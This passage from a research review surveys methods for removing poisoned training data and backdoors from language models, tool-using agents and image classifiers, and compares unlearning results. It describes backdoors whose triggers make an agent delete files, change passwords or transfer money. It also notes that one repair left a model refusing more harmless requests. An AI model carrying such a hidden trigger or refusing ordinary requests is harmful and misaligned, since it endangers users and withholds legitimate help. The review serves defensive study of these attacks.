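Finding the right trigger was essential. When the team trained on guesses from two simpler search methods, attack success stayed between 36% and 100%.

Shen and colleagues compare the repaired model only with the poisoned one, and their figures suggest that the repaired model does not behave like one that was never poisoned. For every attack except denial of service, the repaired model misbehaved less often with the trigger than the poisoned model had without it. The extra examples seem to have made the model generally more cautious. XSTest checks, among other things, whether a model refuses harmless requests, and for the clean-label attack the score fell from 86.80 in the poisoned model to 70.40 in the repaired one. A developer who is mainly worried about the backdoor may accept that drop.

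### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

A developer who knows nothing about the attack has no trigger to train on. Bouger and colleagues propose that the developer plant and then remove a backdoor of their own, hoping that this also removes the attacker's. To test this, they planted eight backdoors in six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. (In one family, the backdoors that switch languages came from the original pretraining.) They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. Each removal took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens, with the trigger in 1% of the texts.

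In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switches to German also suppressed the one that switches to French, and so did removing the backdoors that change the text to upper or lower case. Removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Removing other backdoors had little effect on the two that produce a fixed sentence, whose success rates stayed near 100% on average. Training the same model on clean text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

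Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor tended to remove another when both removals changed the model's internal activations in similar ways. The eight backdoors in the study all used three unusual words as triggers, so an attacker's backdoor might be less similar to the developer's than these were to one another. The study also didn't include a model that never had the backdoors. We need that comparison to know what success rate to aim for, because some of the behaviours, such as continuing a sentence without capital letters, could easily occur by chance.

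*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole procedure on Qwen3-8B, used as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The attacker's triggers, which included place names, a block of internet addresses and a formal writing style, made the agent take actions such as deleting files, changing a password or transferring money. Before the defence, the attacks worked nearly 100% of the time with the trigger and never without it. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the action.

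Huang and colleagues report that planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, they count 19 cases in which the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action instead, 10 in which the attack partly survived and 15 in which it persisted. These cases make up only 38% of the experiments, not the remaining 44%, so the exact share in which the attacker's backdoor was erased is uncertain.

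The defender then fine-tuned the agent to behave normally when the planted trigger appeared. The attacker's success rate was then below 5% in 35 of 40 cases, although planting the trigger had probably already erased some of those backdoors. The rate was below 5% more often when the agent learned to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 cases) than when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18).

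Attackers can make this defence harder by planting several backdoors. When an agent had two to four of them, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of the attackers' 78 (36%). Removing the defender's backdoor still brought the attackers' backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

A 5% success rate is not very reassuring for an agent that can transfer money, because an attacker who can try 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. Huang and colleagues also examined one repaired agent with a tool that estimates which words each layer promotes. The agent behaved normally when given the attacker's trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some middle layers. They did not compare the backdoor results with those of an agent that had never been poisoned.

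### Poison that needs no trigger

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) applied gradient ascent to poisoned data that changes a model's behaviour on every input. They fine-tuned nine models of up to 13 billion parameters to summarize documents. Each poisoned example paired a normal document with a summary that reversed the document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a demographic bias.

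The defender has the fine-tuning data but does not know which examples are poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh estimate how strongly each example influences the model and check the top 20% for the four kinds of manipulation. They then run GA on the flagged examples for at most 50 steps. Because GA has no stopping point of its own, they test the model on 500 clean documents every 10 steps and go back to the previous version if its score has dropped below 95% of the original.

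With 10% of the data poisoned, the model stopped showing the attacker's behaviour in about 85% of cases, with almost no loss in summary quality. Thota and Nilizadeh report 100% for retraining without the examples their detector flagged. This is surprisingly high, because the detector missed some of the poison and the retrained models must still have learned from it. For attacks designed to evade the defence, they report a recovery of 78–82% in the introduction but 89–91% in the results section.

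Poisoning also made models copy more from the source document, a side effect the attacker had not aimed for. Similarity scores were between 0.77 and 0.90 for poisoned models, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for clean ones. After GA, they were between 0.62 and 0.74, typically within 0.02 of the clean model's score. This is better evidence that the models returned to their earlier state than the absence of toxic language is, because the defence did not target copying.

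GA may have done better here than on false facts about famous people because a summarizer is given the source document, so once it stops distorting a fact, it can take the correct one from there. But GA saved little time. It took 14 minutes on average, compared with 18 for retraining, and both also need the 14 minutes of detection. For the larger models, however, Thota and Nilizadeh report about 8 minutes for GA and several hours for retraining.

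### Do these results count as unlearning?

*Position* argues that most work on language models uses the term "machine unlearning" too loosely. It would reserve the term for methods that start from a precisely specified forget set and aim for a model that is approximately indistinguishable from a retrained one. The paper describes making a model refuse, give vague answers or avoid certain text as useful, but recommends other names for this, such as suppression or alignment.

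Poisoning is one of their main examples. They use "derived capability" for something a model learns from the forget set that extends beyond the examples in it. A model trained on unauthorized solutions to math problems might refuse to repeat them and still be better at math. A backdoor is similar because the attacker wants the model to respond to the trigger in new inputs, not recite the poisoned examples. Unlearning has to remove the backdoor if the retrained model doesn't have it.

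The studies of larger models differ in whether they test this:

| Study | What the defender had | What the repaired model was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | All the poisoned passages | The same model before poisoning |
| Chapagain and colleagues | An estimated trigger and clean data | A retrained model |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | Examples flagged by a detector | Retrained and clean models |
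| Shen and colleagues | The attack's effect and the training data | The poisoned model |
| Bouger and colleagues | One of several triggers | The poisoned model, with and without further clean training |
| Huang and colleagues | Only their own planted backdoor | The poisoned model |

The last three studies support the argument about terminology. In Huang and colleagues' study, the defender has no forget set, so there is nothing to leave out in retraining. Shen and colleagues keep the poisoned examples in the final fine-tuning data and outweigh them with new examples. Both methods can greatly weaken an attack, but neither is meant to produce the model that would have existed without the poison.

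The argument is less convincing as a way to sort methods. *Position* lists GA and NPO together as ways of suppressing outputs, yet NPO restored most of the correct facts and GA did not. Neither method comes with a guarantee, so only a comparison with a clean model can show this difference. The paper's evidence that unlearning fails against poison comes entirely from Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose only language model was GPT-2. The later successes show that unlearning doesn't always fail in larger models, but they don't refute that evidence, since they involve different attacks and often a looser standard.

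When researchers can't retrain a large language model to check an unlearning method, *Position* says they can use a substitute, such as the last version of the model from before the forget set was introduced, if they say what it is. Rezaei and colleagues did this, and the comparison clearly showed both that unlearning failed on swapped names and that it succeeded on planted facts. This substitute works only if the poison was added late, for example in fine-tuning. If the poison was spread through the original pretraining data, no earlier clean version of the model exists.

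## What if only some of the poison has been found?

In most of the image experiments described so far, the unlearning methods received every poisoned example. A developer who discovers poison after training will usually find only part of it, because checking data by hand is slow and automatic detectors miss some attacks. The rest stays in the retain set, which makes unlearning harder and undermines the standard researchers usually use to judge it.

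### Why retraining stops being a good standard

A model retrained without the known poison can still learn the attack from any poison left in the retain set. An unlearning method that imitated retraining perfectly would then leave the attack in the model too.

Goel and colleagues defined a separate problem for this situation, which they named corrective unlearning. Its aim is to repair the harm done by bad training data when the developer has identified only part of that data. The part identified is the discovery rate:

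discovery rate = (poisoned examples found) / (all poisoned examples in the training data)

Goel and colleagues assume that the found examples are a random sample of the poison, as they would be if the developer carefully checked a random part of the training data. The discovery rate then equals, on average, the share of the data checked. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, checking 5,000 would turn up about 50 of the poisoned images, and finding 400 would require checking about 40,000.

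Two scores measure success:

corrected accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y, for x in the affected domain]

retain accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y, for x outside the affected domain]

Here M is the unlearned model, x a new input and y its true label. The affected domain is the set of inputs on which the poison does harm, so for a backdoor it contains every image with the trigger. Corrected accuracy is a stricter test than attack success rate, because replacing the attacker's label with another wrong one lowers the attack success rate but doesn't raise corrected accuracy. For both scores, the reference is a model retrained without any of the poison, found or not. Experimenters can train this model because they planted the poison, but a developer can't. Goel and colleagues then ask how high the discovery rate must be before a method reaches, say, 90% of the reference model's corrected accuracy.

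They acknowledge that the affected domain is sometimes hard to identify, for instance in a targeted attack.

### Results at different discovery rates

Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10. In the first, they added a small white patch to 500 training images (1% of the data) and changed the labels to class 0. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 images in total. They varied the share of corrupted images that had been found from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

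| Method | Trigger | Confused cats and dogs | Change in retain accuracy (trigger test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No improvement below 80% discovery | Improved steadily with discovery | +0.75 points |
| GD on the retain set | Poor until most of the poison was found | Better than SCRUB | +0.97 |
| SCRUB | Poor, but better than GD | Worse than GD | +0.69 |
| Bad teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.29 |
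| SSD | Worked at 10% discovery | No improvement | −8.94 |

Retraining failed against the trigger because every undiscovered triggered image has the label 0, and no clean image shows the patch with a different label. At 80% discovery, 100 of these triggered images remain. In the confused classes, by contrast, half the labels are swapped, so the training data contain as many cats labeled "dog" as cats labeled "cat". Correct labels therefore become the majority as the developer removes wrong ones.

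Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they planted only 100 triggered images in total, which suggests that about 100 are enough to create the backdoor. If the backdoor's survival depends on the number of poisoned examples left behind, an attacker can raise the share that a developer must find by planting more. The same would apply to the language models that Souly and colleagues studied, where a backdoor took somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. If an attacker planted 1,000, a developer who relied on retraining would have to find between 75% and 90% of them.

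SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the whole training set, needed only 50 of the 500 triggered images to remove the trigger, so corrective unlearning is possible at a low discovery rate. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about 9 points, and it did not help with the confused classes at any discovery rate. SCRUB also removed the trigger when much of the poison was still undiscovered, but on the two-class medical dataset, where moving away from a wrong label leads to the right one.

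Goel and colleagues also warn against testing only on new inputs. When they swapped only a few labels between two classes, the models classified new images of those classes about as well as before, yet still gave the mislabeled training images their false labels after unlearning.

The trigger test is somewhat artificial, because a person who looked at 50 images with the same white patch and label would guess the attack and could search the rest of the data for the patch. Goel and colleagues deliberately exclude such a search because they want methods that work without knowing the type of corruption. They also doubt that the found examples can always reveal the rest. Results in learning theory suggest that finding the rest may be impossible when the found set is small, the data have many dimensions and the alteration is hard to see.

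### Untraining and unlearning

In April 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues argued that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. They proposed the term "untraining" for removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their sense, removes the whole pattern that those examples represent, including its influence through examples outside the forget set.

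The two goals have different target models. If S_full is the set of all training examples that show the unwanted behaviour, and A, D and S have the same meaning as in the (ε, δ) definition, the targets are

untraining: A(D∖S)

unlearning: A(D∖S_full)

The two targets are identical when S contains every example of the behaviour, which for poison means a discovery rate of 100%. At 50%, retraining without the found examples is perfect untraining, but the backdoor may still work as well as before. The same is true of a method that satisfies the (ε, δ) definition with both numbers at zero, because its target is also A(D∖S).

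Corrective unlearning aims for the second target using only S. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this target can be ambiguous, since a partial forget set doesn't uniquely specify a behaviour. Suppose the developer has 50 images of various objects with a white patch, all labeled "airplane". They could be examples of the rule "patch means airplane" or of the class "airplane", and a method that removed the class would destroy the model's ability to recognize airplanes. Randomly mislabeled images may share no pattern, so removing the influence of the known mistakes would correct those but give little information about the others.

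The distinction can't explain the failures that Pawelczyk and colleagues reported, because with a complete forget set both goals lead to the same retrained model.

### Potion: a more careful version of SSD

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tried to keep SSD's success when little of the poison has been found, while reducing the damage. They traced part of the damage to how Goel and colleagues had tuned SSD, which rewarded changing the predicted class of as many found examples as possible. But with ten classes, about a tenth of the triggered images really belong to class 0, so changing the prediction for those images makes the model wrong.

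Potion therefore stops earlier. It begins with a selection threshold so high that SSD changes very few weights, then checks how often the model still gives the found examples the attacker's label. If that share is above 20% of its original value, Potion lowers the threshold and tries again from the original model. The trigger's effect tends to disappear suddenly, which makes the stopping point fairly easy to spot. Schoepf and colleagues found that results were stable over a range of cutoffs, but cutoffs below about 10% damaged the model, and cutoffs of 50% or more could leave the trigger working.

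The second change concerns the estimate of a weight's importance. If an unreliable estimate puts a weight's importance for the whole training set near zero, its relative importance for the forget set becomes huge and SSD shrinks a weight that it should have left alone. Potion uses

Ωᵢ = average over examples of |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θᵢ|

where ‖f(x)‖ is the length of the model's output vector and θᵢ is the weight. An earlier variant used the square of that length. The derivative of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the derivative of ‖f‖, so squaring gives extra weight to examples with large outputs and produces more extreme values.

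Schoepf and colleagues ran the trigger test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, of which 10% to 100% had been discovered. The "healed" column shows accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison.

| Method | Poison healed | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.5% | 3.8 points |
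| SSD as Goel and colleagues tuned it | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Retraining without the found poison | 40.7% | none |
| No unlearning | 18.2% | – |

When the developer had found only one poisoned image, Potion still healed 68% on average, though results varied widely between runs. Retraining healed 19.5%, about the same as doing nothing.

To use Potion, a developer needs some poisoned examples with their false labels, and importances calculated on the full training data. That data may contain undiscovered poison, as long as the poison is too rare to affect the averages much. On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

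Potion works less well when the trigger covers the whole image. Schoepf and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, on a small set of photographs in ten classes. With the same settings, Potion healed 97% for the white patch but 81% for a faint wave pattern laid over the image. It healed 71% for a patch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They didn't try it on mislabeled images without a trigger because such images have no common feature to remove.

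Clean-label poison would probably defeat the stopping rule as well. The poisoned frog images in a gradient-matching attack are correctly labeled, so a search that continues until the model no longer classifies them as frogs will damage the model before it stops.

### Discovery rate and regularity

Potion's success against triggers and SSD's failure on confused classes suggest that whether a method works depends on more than the discovery rate. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, add a second dimension, regularity, which describes how much the corrupted examples have in common. They propose measuring it by training models on some of the corrupted examples and checking how often those models give a held-out one its corrupted label. Models trained on other triggered images will do so almost every time, whereas random labels have no pattern to generalize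 from.

Schoepf and colleagues mapped the performance of each method with discovery rate on one axis and regularity on the other. They used three levels of regularity: randomly mislabeled images (low), two confused classes (medium) and a trigger (high). Each method worked in only one part of the map:

- Retraining and SCRUB do well when the developer has found nearly everything. As the discovery rate falls, their performance drops most suddenly for the trigger, because a few leftover examples teach the whole pattern. A leftover random label affects little beyond its own image.
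- Potion does well on triggers at any discovery rate, but fails on the less regular corruptions even when the developer has found all the bad data.
- Example-tied dropout does well on random labels and fails on triggers. This is a way of training rather than an unlearning method. In each layer, all images share some neurons, while each image also has its own random selection from a second group. One-off mistakes tend to collect in the second group, which the developer switches off after training.

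A developer who doesn't know what kind of corruption they face could therefore easily pick the wrong method. Schoepf and colleagues designed REM to work across the full range of cases.

### Redirecting the corruption into added neurons

REM starts from a model trained in the ordinary way and has four steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons with random weights to the network.
2. **Remove.** Apply a version of NPO to the found examples, changing only the original part of the network. Stop when the model gives fewer than 20% of them their corrupted labels. This step doesn't use the retain set, so it can't teach the model the undiscovered corruption again, but it lowers ordinary accuracy.
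3. **Repair and redirect.** Train on all the data, including the found bad examples. Each image can use only a random fifth of the added neurons, but all the found examples use the same fifth.
4. **Drop.** Delete the added neurons and keep the original part.

The third step is unusual because it deliberately trains the network on known poison. In the setting that Schoepf and colleagues used, it maximizes

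2·log(1 + r_found) − 2·log(1 + r_all)

Here r_found is the loss of the original part alone on the found examples, divided by its starting value, and r_all is the loss of the expanded network on all the training data, also divided by its starting value. Maximizing the expression raises r_found and lowers r_all. The expanded network has to fit the corrupted labels while its original part fits them less well, so the added neurons have to fit them instead.

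The hope is that undiscovered corruption will also move into the added neurons. Each undiscovered triggered image has its own random fifth of these neurons, which on average includes only a fifth of the neurons that the found examples share. This partial overlap was enough in the trigger test when half of the corrupted images had been found. The original part of the network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the corrupted images at the start and about 10% after five epochs. When Schoepf and colleagues switched the added neurons back on, the attacker's label returned.

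The next table averages results over ten discovery rates and all three kinds of corruption, with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. "Healed" is the share of corrupted training images that the model classifies correctly. The combined score is this share multiplied by ordinary accuracy in each run, then averaged across runs.

| Method | Healed | Ordinary accuracy | Combined score | Time, as a share of training |
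|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 | 10.7% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 | 0.2% |
| GA | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 | 0.2% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 | 100% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7 | 14.0% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 | 9.1% |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 | – |

GA did surprisingly well in the tests by Schoepf and colleagues, given that it ruined the classifier in those by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The stopping rule may explain this, since Schoepf and colleagues stopped GA, like NPO, once the model no longer predicted most of the false labels. GA's good result is also an average, and GA was weak on the less regular corruptions.

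REM's lead depends on the setup. The figures above come from a network with half the usual capacity, which has less room to memorize random labels. On the full-size network, REM's combined score fell to 59.7, still ahead of NPO at 47.2. Potion's rank is uncertain because it scored 67.7 in a second set of runs, up from 36.2. Schoepf and colleagues say these runs differed in the size of the masks (the selections of added neurons), but they don't explain the jump.

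Redirection also seems to account for only a small part of REM's improvement over NPO, although Schoepf and colleagues call it essential. NPO alone scored 56.4 and full REM scored 73.4. A version without redirection, which repaired the model on the retain set and kept applying NPO to the found examples, scored 69.8, so most of the improvement came from combining repair with continued forgetting.

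REM requires the full training set, some found examples with their corrupted labels, and enough memory for the larger network. It also has the weaknesses of whichever method performs the removal step. Since that step stops when the model no longer predicts the labels of the found examples, REM would have the same difficulty with clean-label poison as Potion does. Schoepf and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

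### Subtracting the corruption without the training data

Some developers don't have any of the training data, perhaps because a licence expired or another company trained the model. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a method for this case called CUTS. The developer needs to know what type of corruption the model has learned, but needs none of the original data. The developer collects a small set of similar images and corrupts them in the same way, for example by adding the trigger and the attacker's label.

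CUTS relies on task arithmetic, which treats the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning as a vector that one can add or subtract. The developer first fine-tunes the poisoned model on the newly corrupted images, which makes the corruption stronger. The change in the weights gives the direction of the corruption, and the developer then moves the model the opposite way:

τ = θ_proxy − θ_mix

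θ_new = θ_mix − α·τ

Here θ_mix is the poisoned model's weights, θ_proxy is its weights after the extra fine-tuning, and α sets the size of the correction. If the fine-tuning took a single gradient step, τ would be −η∇ℓ and the correction would be ordinary gradient ascent. With many steps, τ is the net change in the weights as the model learns more of the corruption.

CUTS tries 80 values of α between 0.05 and 4. When the poison is a trigger, it picks the smallest value that brings the attack success rate on the corrupted images down to 1%. When the poison is wrong labels, there is no attack to measure, so CUTS picks the α at which images with similar internal representations most often get the same predicted class, with a penalty if the model predicts too few classes.

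Mozafari and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, after fine-tuning it on data in which 2%, 10% or 20% of the images carried a trigger. They scored each method by multiplying the model's ordinary accuracy by the share of attacks that failed. CUTS scored 90.3 on average, close to the 94.5 of a model trained only on the clean part of the data. Fine-tuning on a small set of clean images scored zero because the trigger still worked every time. Potion scored 54.5 and ruined the model at the higher poisoning rates, but the comparison may be unfair because Potion normally uses importances from the full training data.

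For wrong labels, CUTS recovered 69% of the lost accuracy in CLIP but only 35% in networks trained from random weights. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the directions for clean and corrupted learning easier to separate. They didn't know the pattern of errors in Clothing1M, a collection of shopping photographs with naturally occurring label errors, so they simulated it with random labels. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labeled images instead reached 71.6%, but correct labels cost more to obtain than random ones.

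In most of the tests of CUTS, the extra images amounted to only 2% of the training set. But to use it against a backdoor, the developer has to be able to reproduce the trigger and know its target label, which is often the hardest part of the investigation. The published trigger tests used the same trigger in the extra images as in the original poison, so they don't show how well the method would work if the developer's guess were slightly wrong.

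### Tracing the poison from one wrong answer

A developer may first learn of an attack from its effect, such as when the model classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such error and searches the training data for its cause. This method increases the share of the poison that is found, rather than trying to make unlearning work when that share is small.

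Δ-Influence uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. Li and colleagues found that ranking training images by this estimate alone missed much of the poison. They therefore look at how the estimates change when they alter the affected image:

1. Take an input that the attack has affected, and estimate the influence of every training example on the model's answer.
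2. Pair the input with a random label and change the image slightly, for instance by blurring or rotating it.
3. Estimate the influences again and subtract the old values from the new ones.
4. Repeat this with several different alterations.
5. Flag a training example if its influence falls sharply under nearly all of them.

The new label breaks the link between the poison and the attacker's answer, so the influence of poisoned examples drops with each alteration. The influence of clean examples shows no consistent trend. Some clean examples also lose influence sharply under one alteration, so the method requires a drop under many.

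Li and colleagues tested three attacks on a ResNet-18: a patch in the corner of the image, a nearly invisible pattern across the whole image, and the gradient-matching attack that no method could remove in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The invisible-pattern attack on CIFAR-100 poisoned 125 of the 50,000 training images. Li and colleagues report that Δ-Influence led to better unlearning than five other detection methods in every setting. Unlike Potion and REM, Δ-Influence doesn't depend on the poison having false labels, so it can also help against clean-label attacks.

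The search requires access to the complete training set and the model's gradients, and the developer must repeat the influence calculation for each alteration. The developer must also set the thresholds for flagging an example. Li and colleagues tuned theirs on a small validation set to balance detections against false alarms, which presumably requires some examples already known to be poisoned or clean. The search cannot begin until someone notices an affected output, so it cannot find a backdoor that the attacker has not yet used.

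Any detector will also flag some clean examples, a problem Goel and colleagues did not test. Li and colleagues found that SSD and SCRUB removed the poison when the flagged set was reasonably accurate, but lowered the model's accuracy considerably when it contained many clean images. Both methods push the model away from whatever is in the forget set, so wrongly flagged images cause it to lose useful knowledge. Retraining and continued training on the retain set were much less sensitive to these errors, since losing a few clean images from a large dataset does little harm. Against gradient matching, retraining is safer than continued training, which hardly weakened that attack in the tests with a complete forget set.

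## Why does poison survive unlearning?

How well unlearning works depends on the attack and the method, and any explanation has to account for that. When every poisoned image was known, gradient descent on clean data (GD) recovered most of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison, but hardly affected targeted poison or Gaussian noise. Gradient ascent (GA) weakened some attacks but damaged the model. SSD removed a trigger but couldn't undo the confusion between cats and dogs. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Most of the evidence for them comes from models much simpler than the ones in which unlearning failed, or from experiments that unlearned clean data.

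### Does poison move the model too far?

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model's parameters further than the same number of clean examples would. An unlearning method then has to make a larger change to undo the effect, and may reach its compute limit before it finishes.

To test this, they took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and used it only to turn each image into a list of features. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those features. Its loss is convex with a single lowest point, so differences between models would not come from training ending in different places. They trained on 50,000 examples, trained again without 384 of them, and added up the absolute differences between the two sets of parameters. For both indiscriminate and targeted poison, leaving out 384 poisoned examples changed the parameters much more than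 leaving out 384 random clean ones.

The experiment shows that poison has a large effect on a linear classifier, as attackers intend. It doesn't show that unlearning fails in deep networks because poison moves the model too far, and the deep-network results suggest otherwise. GD repaired indiscriminate poison better than any other kind, even though this poison moved the linear classifier a long way. It removed none of the trace of Gaussian noise, which has no significant effect on accuracy and presumably moves the model little. If distance were the obstacle, more compute should also have helped EUk, but it didn't.

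Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give further evidence that distance is not the main obstacle. They fine-tuned image classifiers to copy a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set. This took less than 5% of the compute needed for retraining, and the classifiers closely matched retrained models even on images outside the sample. A model that behaves like the retrained one must therefore lie close to the original. For these forget sets, the usual methods failed because they lacked information about which model to move toward. The sets were clean, so poison could still be different.

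### Does poison move the model in a different direction?

Pawelczyk and colleagues also hypothesize that poison shifts the parameters at right angles to the directions in which clean examples move them. Training on clean data would then do little to reverse the shift.

They tested this on a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They generated 10,000 clean examples with 1,000 input coordinates each. The first 50 coordinates had a standard deviation of 1, and the other 950 had a standard deviation of 0.01. They then created 1,000 indiscriminate poison examples and calculated the shift from the poisoned model to one trained without the poison. The cosine of the angle between this shift and the steps of gradient descent on clean data was small, so gradient descent was hardly moving towards the retrained model.

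For comparison, they repeated the measurement with 3,200 clean examples in place of the poison. They chose that number so that the model would have to move equally far in both cases. Distance therefore can't explain any difference in the angles.

This experiment also has limits. In a linear regression, how fast GD corrects a weight depends on the variance of its input. GD therefore corrects weights on the last 950 coordinates about 10,000 times more slowly than weights on the first 50, but it would eventually correct them. The team also built these low-variance directions into the data and used indiscriminate poison, whose effects GD mostly repairs in a deep network.

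### A model with two weights

If clean data leave a direction completely empty, GD can never correct it. Consider a model with two weights, both starting at zero:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

loss = ½(prediction − y)²

Every clean input has x₂ = 0. One poisoned example, with input (0, 1) and label 1, has pushed the weight w₂ to 0.9. The developer deletes the example and continues training on the clean data.

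The gradient for w₂ is (prediction − y)·x₂. Every clean input has x₂ = 0, so the gradient is zero and w₂ stays at 0.9 however long the training lasts. Clean accuracy is unaffected, because w₂ has no effect on clean predictions. A retrained model would have w₂ = 0, since nothing would have moved it from its starting value. x₂ works like a trigger, because setting it to 1 adds 0.9 to the prediction.

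Weight decay would help, but very slowly at realistic settings. It shrinks every weight at each step, multiplying w₂ by (1 − ηλ), where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. The clean data counteract this shrinkage for w₁ but not for w₂, so w₂ falls towards zero. For GD, Pawelczyk and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, a decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, which makes the steps effectively ten times larger. Assuming batches of 128 images, ten epochs would reduce w₂ from 0.9 to about 0.88, and halving it would take about 360 epochs.

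Noise would not bring w₂ back to zero, because random steps have no preferred direction. At the larger of Pawelczyk and colleagues' two noise levels, w₂ would typically end within 0.001 of where it began. The noise would have to be hundreds of times larger to hide whether w₂ started at 0.9 or 0. The example therefore doesn't explain why noisy gradient descent removed most of the detectable Gaussian trace from the image classifier. One possible reason is that the trace was faint and small random changes to millions of parameters add up.

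### Clean data can survive in the same way

The orthogonal shift doesn't depend on the forgotten example being poison. Suppose a linear model has more weights than training examples, and that the original model θ and the retrained model θ′ both fit the retained data exactly. For every retained input x with label y,

θ·x = y = θ′·x, so (θ − θ′)·x = 0

The shift that unlearning has to make is then orthogonal to every retained input, whatever was in the forget set.

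Georgiev and colleagues found almost exactly this when they removed five random clean examples from the 100 used to fit a linear regression with 400 weights. Less than 0.01% of the required shift lay in directions that the retained examples covered. GD made progress in the other directions only because of a penalty on large weights, which acts like weight decay. When they made the penalty 100 times stronger, GD converged slightly faster than the method that copied a retrained model's outputs.

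The orthogonality hypothesis can therefore explain why GD fails, but not why poison would be harder to remove than clean data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) also reports that unlearned and retrained models can remain distinguishable on slightly perturbed test inputs when all the data are clean, which it treats as a privacy risk. Poison may differ from clean data only in that its surviving influence does obvious harm.

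*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves more generally that if a model fits all its training data exactly, the loss gradients on both the retain set and the forget set are zero, so an update built from them leaves the model unchanged, apart from any added noise. In the two-weight example, GA can begin to change the weights only because w₂ stopped at 0.9. If w₂ were exactly 1, the poison's gradient would be zero. Real classifiers rarely fit their labels exactly, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

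Block and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for instance the one with the smallest weights. Their method simplifies the model while keeping its predictions on the retained data unchanged, to a first approximation. In the two-weight example, it could set w₂ to zero without using the poisoned example. Pawelczyk and colleagues' claim that complete unlearning requires gradients from the poison is therefore too strong, at least where retraining would produce the simplest model. Block and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones, including in a data-poisoning experiment.

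For deep networks, *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) derives a similar condition. A small change to the weights leaves the loss on every retained example the same if the change is orthogonal to the gradients of all those losses. Many directions meet this condition when a network has far more parameters than training examples.

The direct test of the direction hypothesis is weak, but the hypothesis fits the uneven results better than distance does. Clean images can correct a general loss of accuracy or a confusion between cats and dogs, but none of them contains the trigger, the targeted truck or the recorded noise. The hypothesis also fits Bouger and colleagues' finding that clean training left backdoors intact in an 8-billion-parameter language model, but it doesn't explain why methods that train on the poison itself also fail.

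### The missing target

Suppose the developer runs GA on the poisoned example in the two-weight model, with a step size of 0.1. Each step changes w₂ to w₂ + 0.1(w₂ − 1), so the distance between w₂ and 1 grows by 10%. After n steps,

w₂ = 1 − 0.1 × 1.1ⁿ

| Steps of GA | w₂ | Loss on the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 36 | −2.09 | 4.8 |
| 48 | −8.70 | 47 |

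A retrained model would have a loss of 0.5 on the poison, so the developer should stop after 24 steps. But GA only increases the loss, and the developer can't know to stop at 0.5 without knowing what retraining would produce. Clean accuracy doesn't help either, because it is the same in every row. After 48 steps, the model is much further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning.

Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem and credit Hayes and colleagues (2024) with identifying it. The problem is worse with several examples, because each may need a different stopping point. Suppose a second poisoned example acts on a third weight and has pushed it to 0.99. GA with the same step size would need about 48 steps to bring that weight near zero, and by then w₂ would be at −8.7. Georgiev and colleagues saw the same pattern when they applied SCRUB to a CIFAR-10 classifier.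 The classifier's outputs on different images in the forget set came to resemble a retrained model's at different times, and many then moved past them.

The stopping rules in Potion and REM amount to guesses at the target, while Georgiev and colleagues' method, Datamodel Matching, is designed to predict it.

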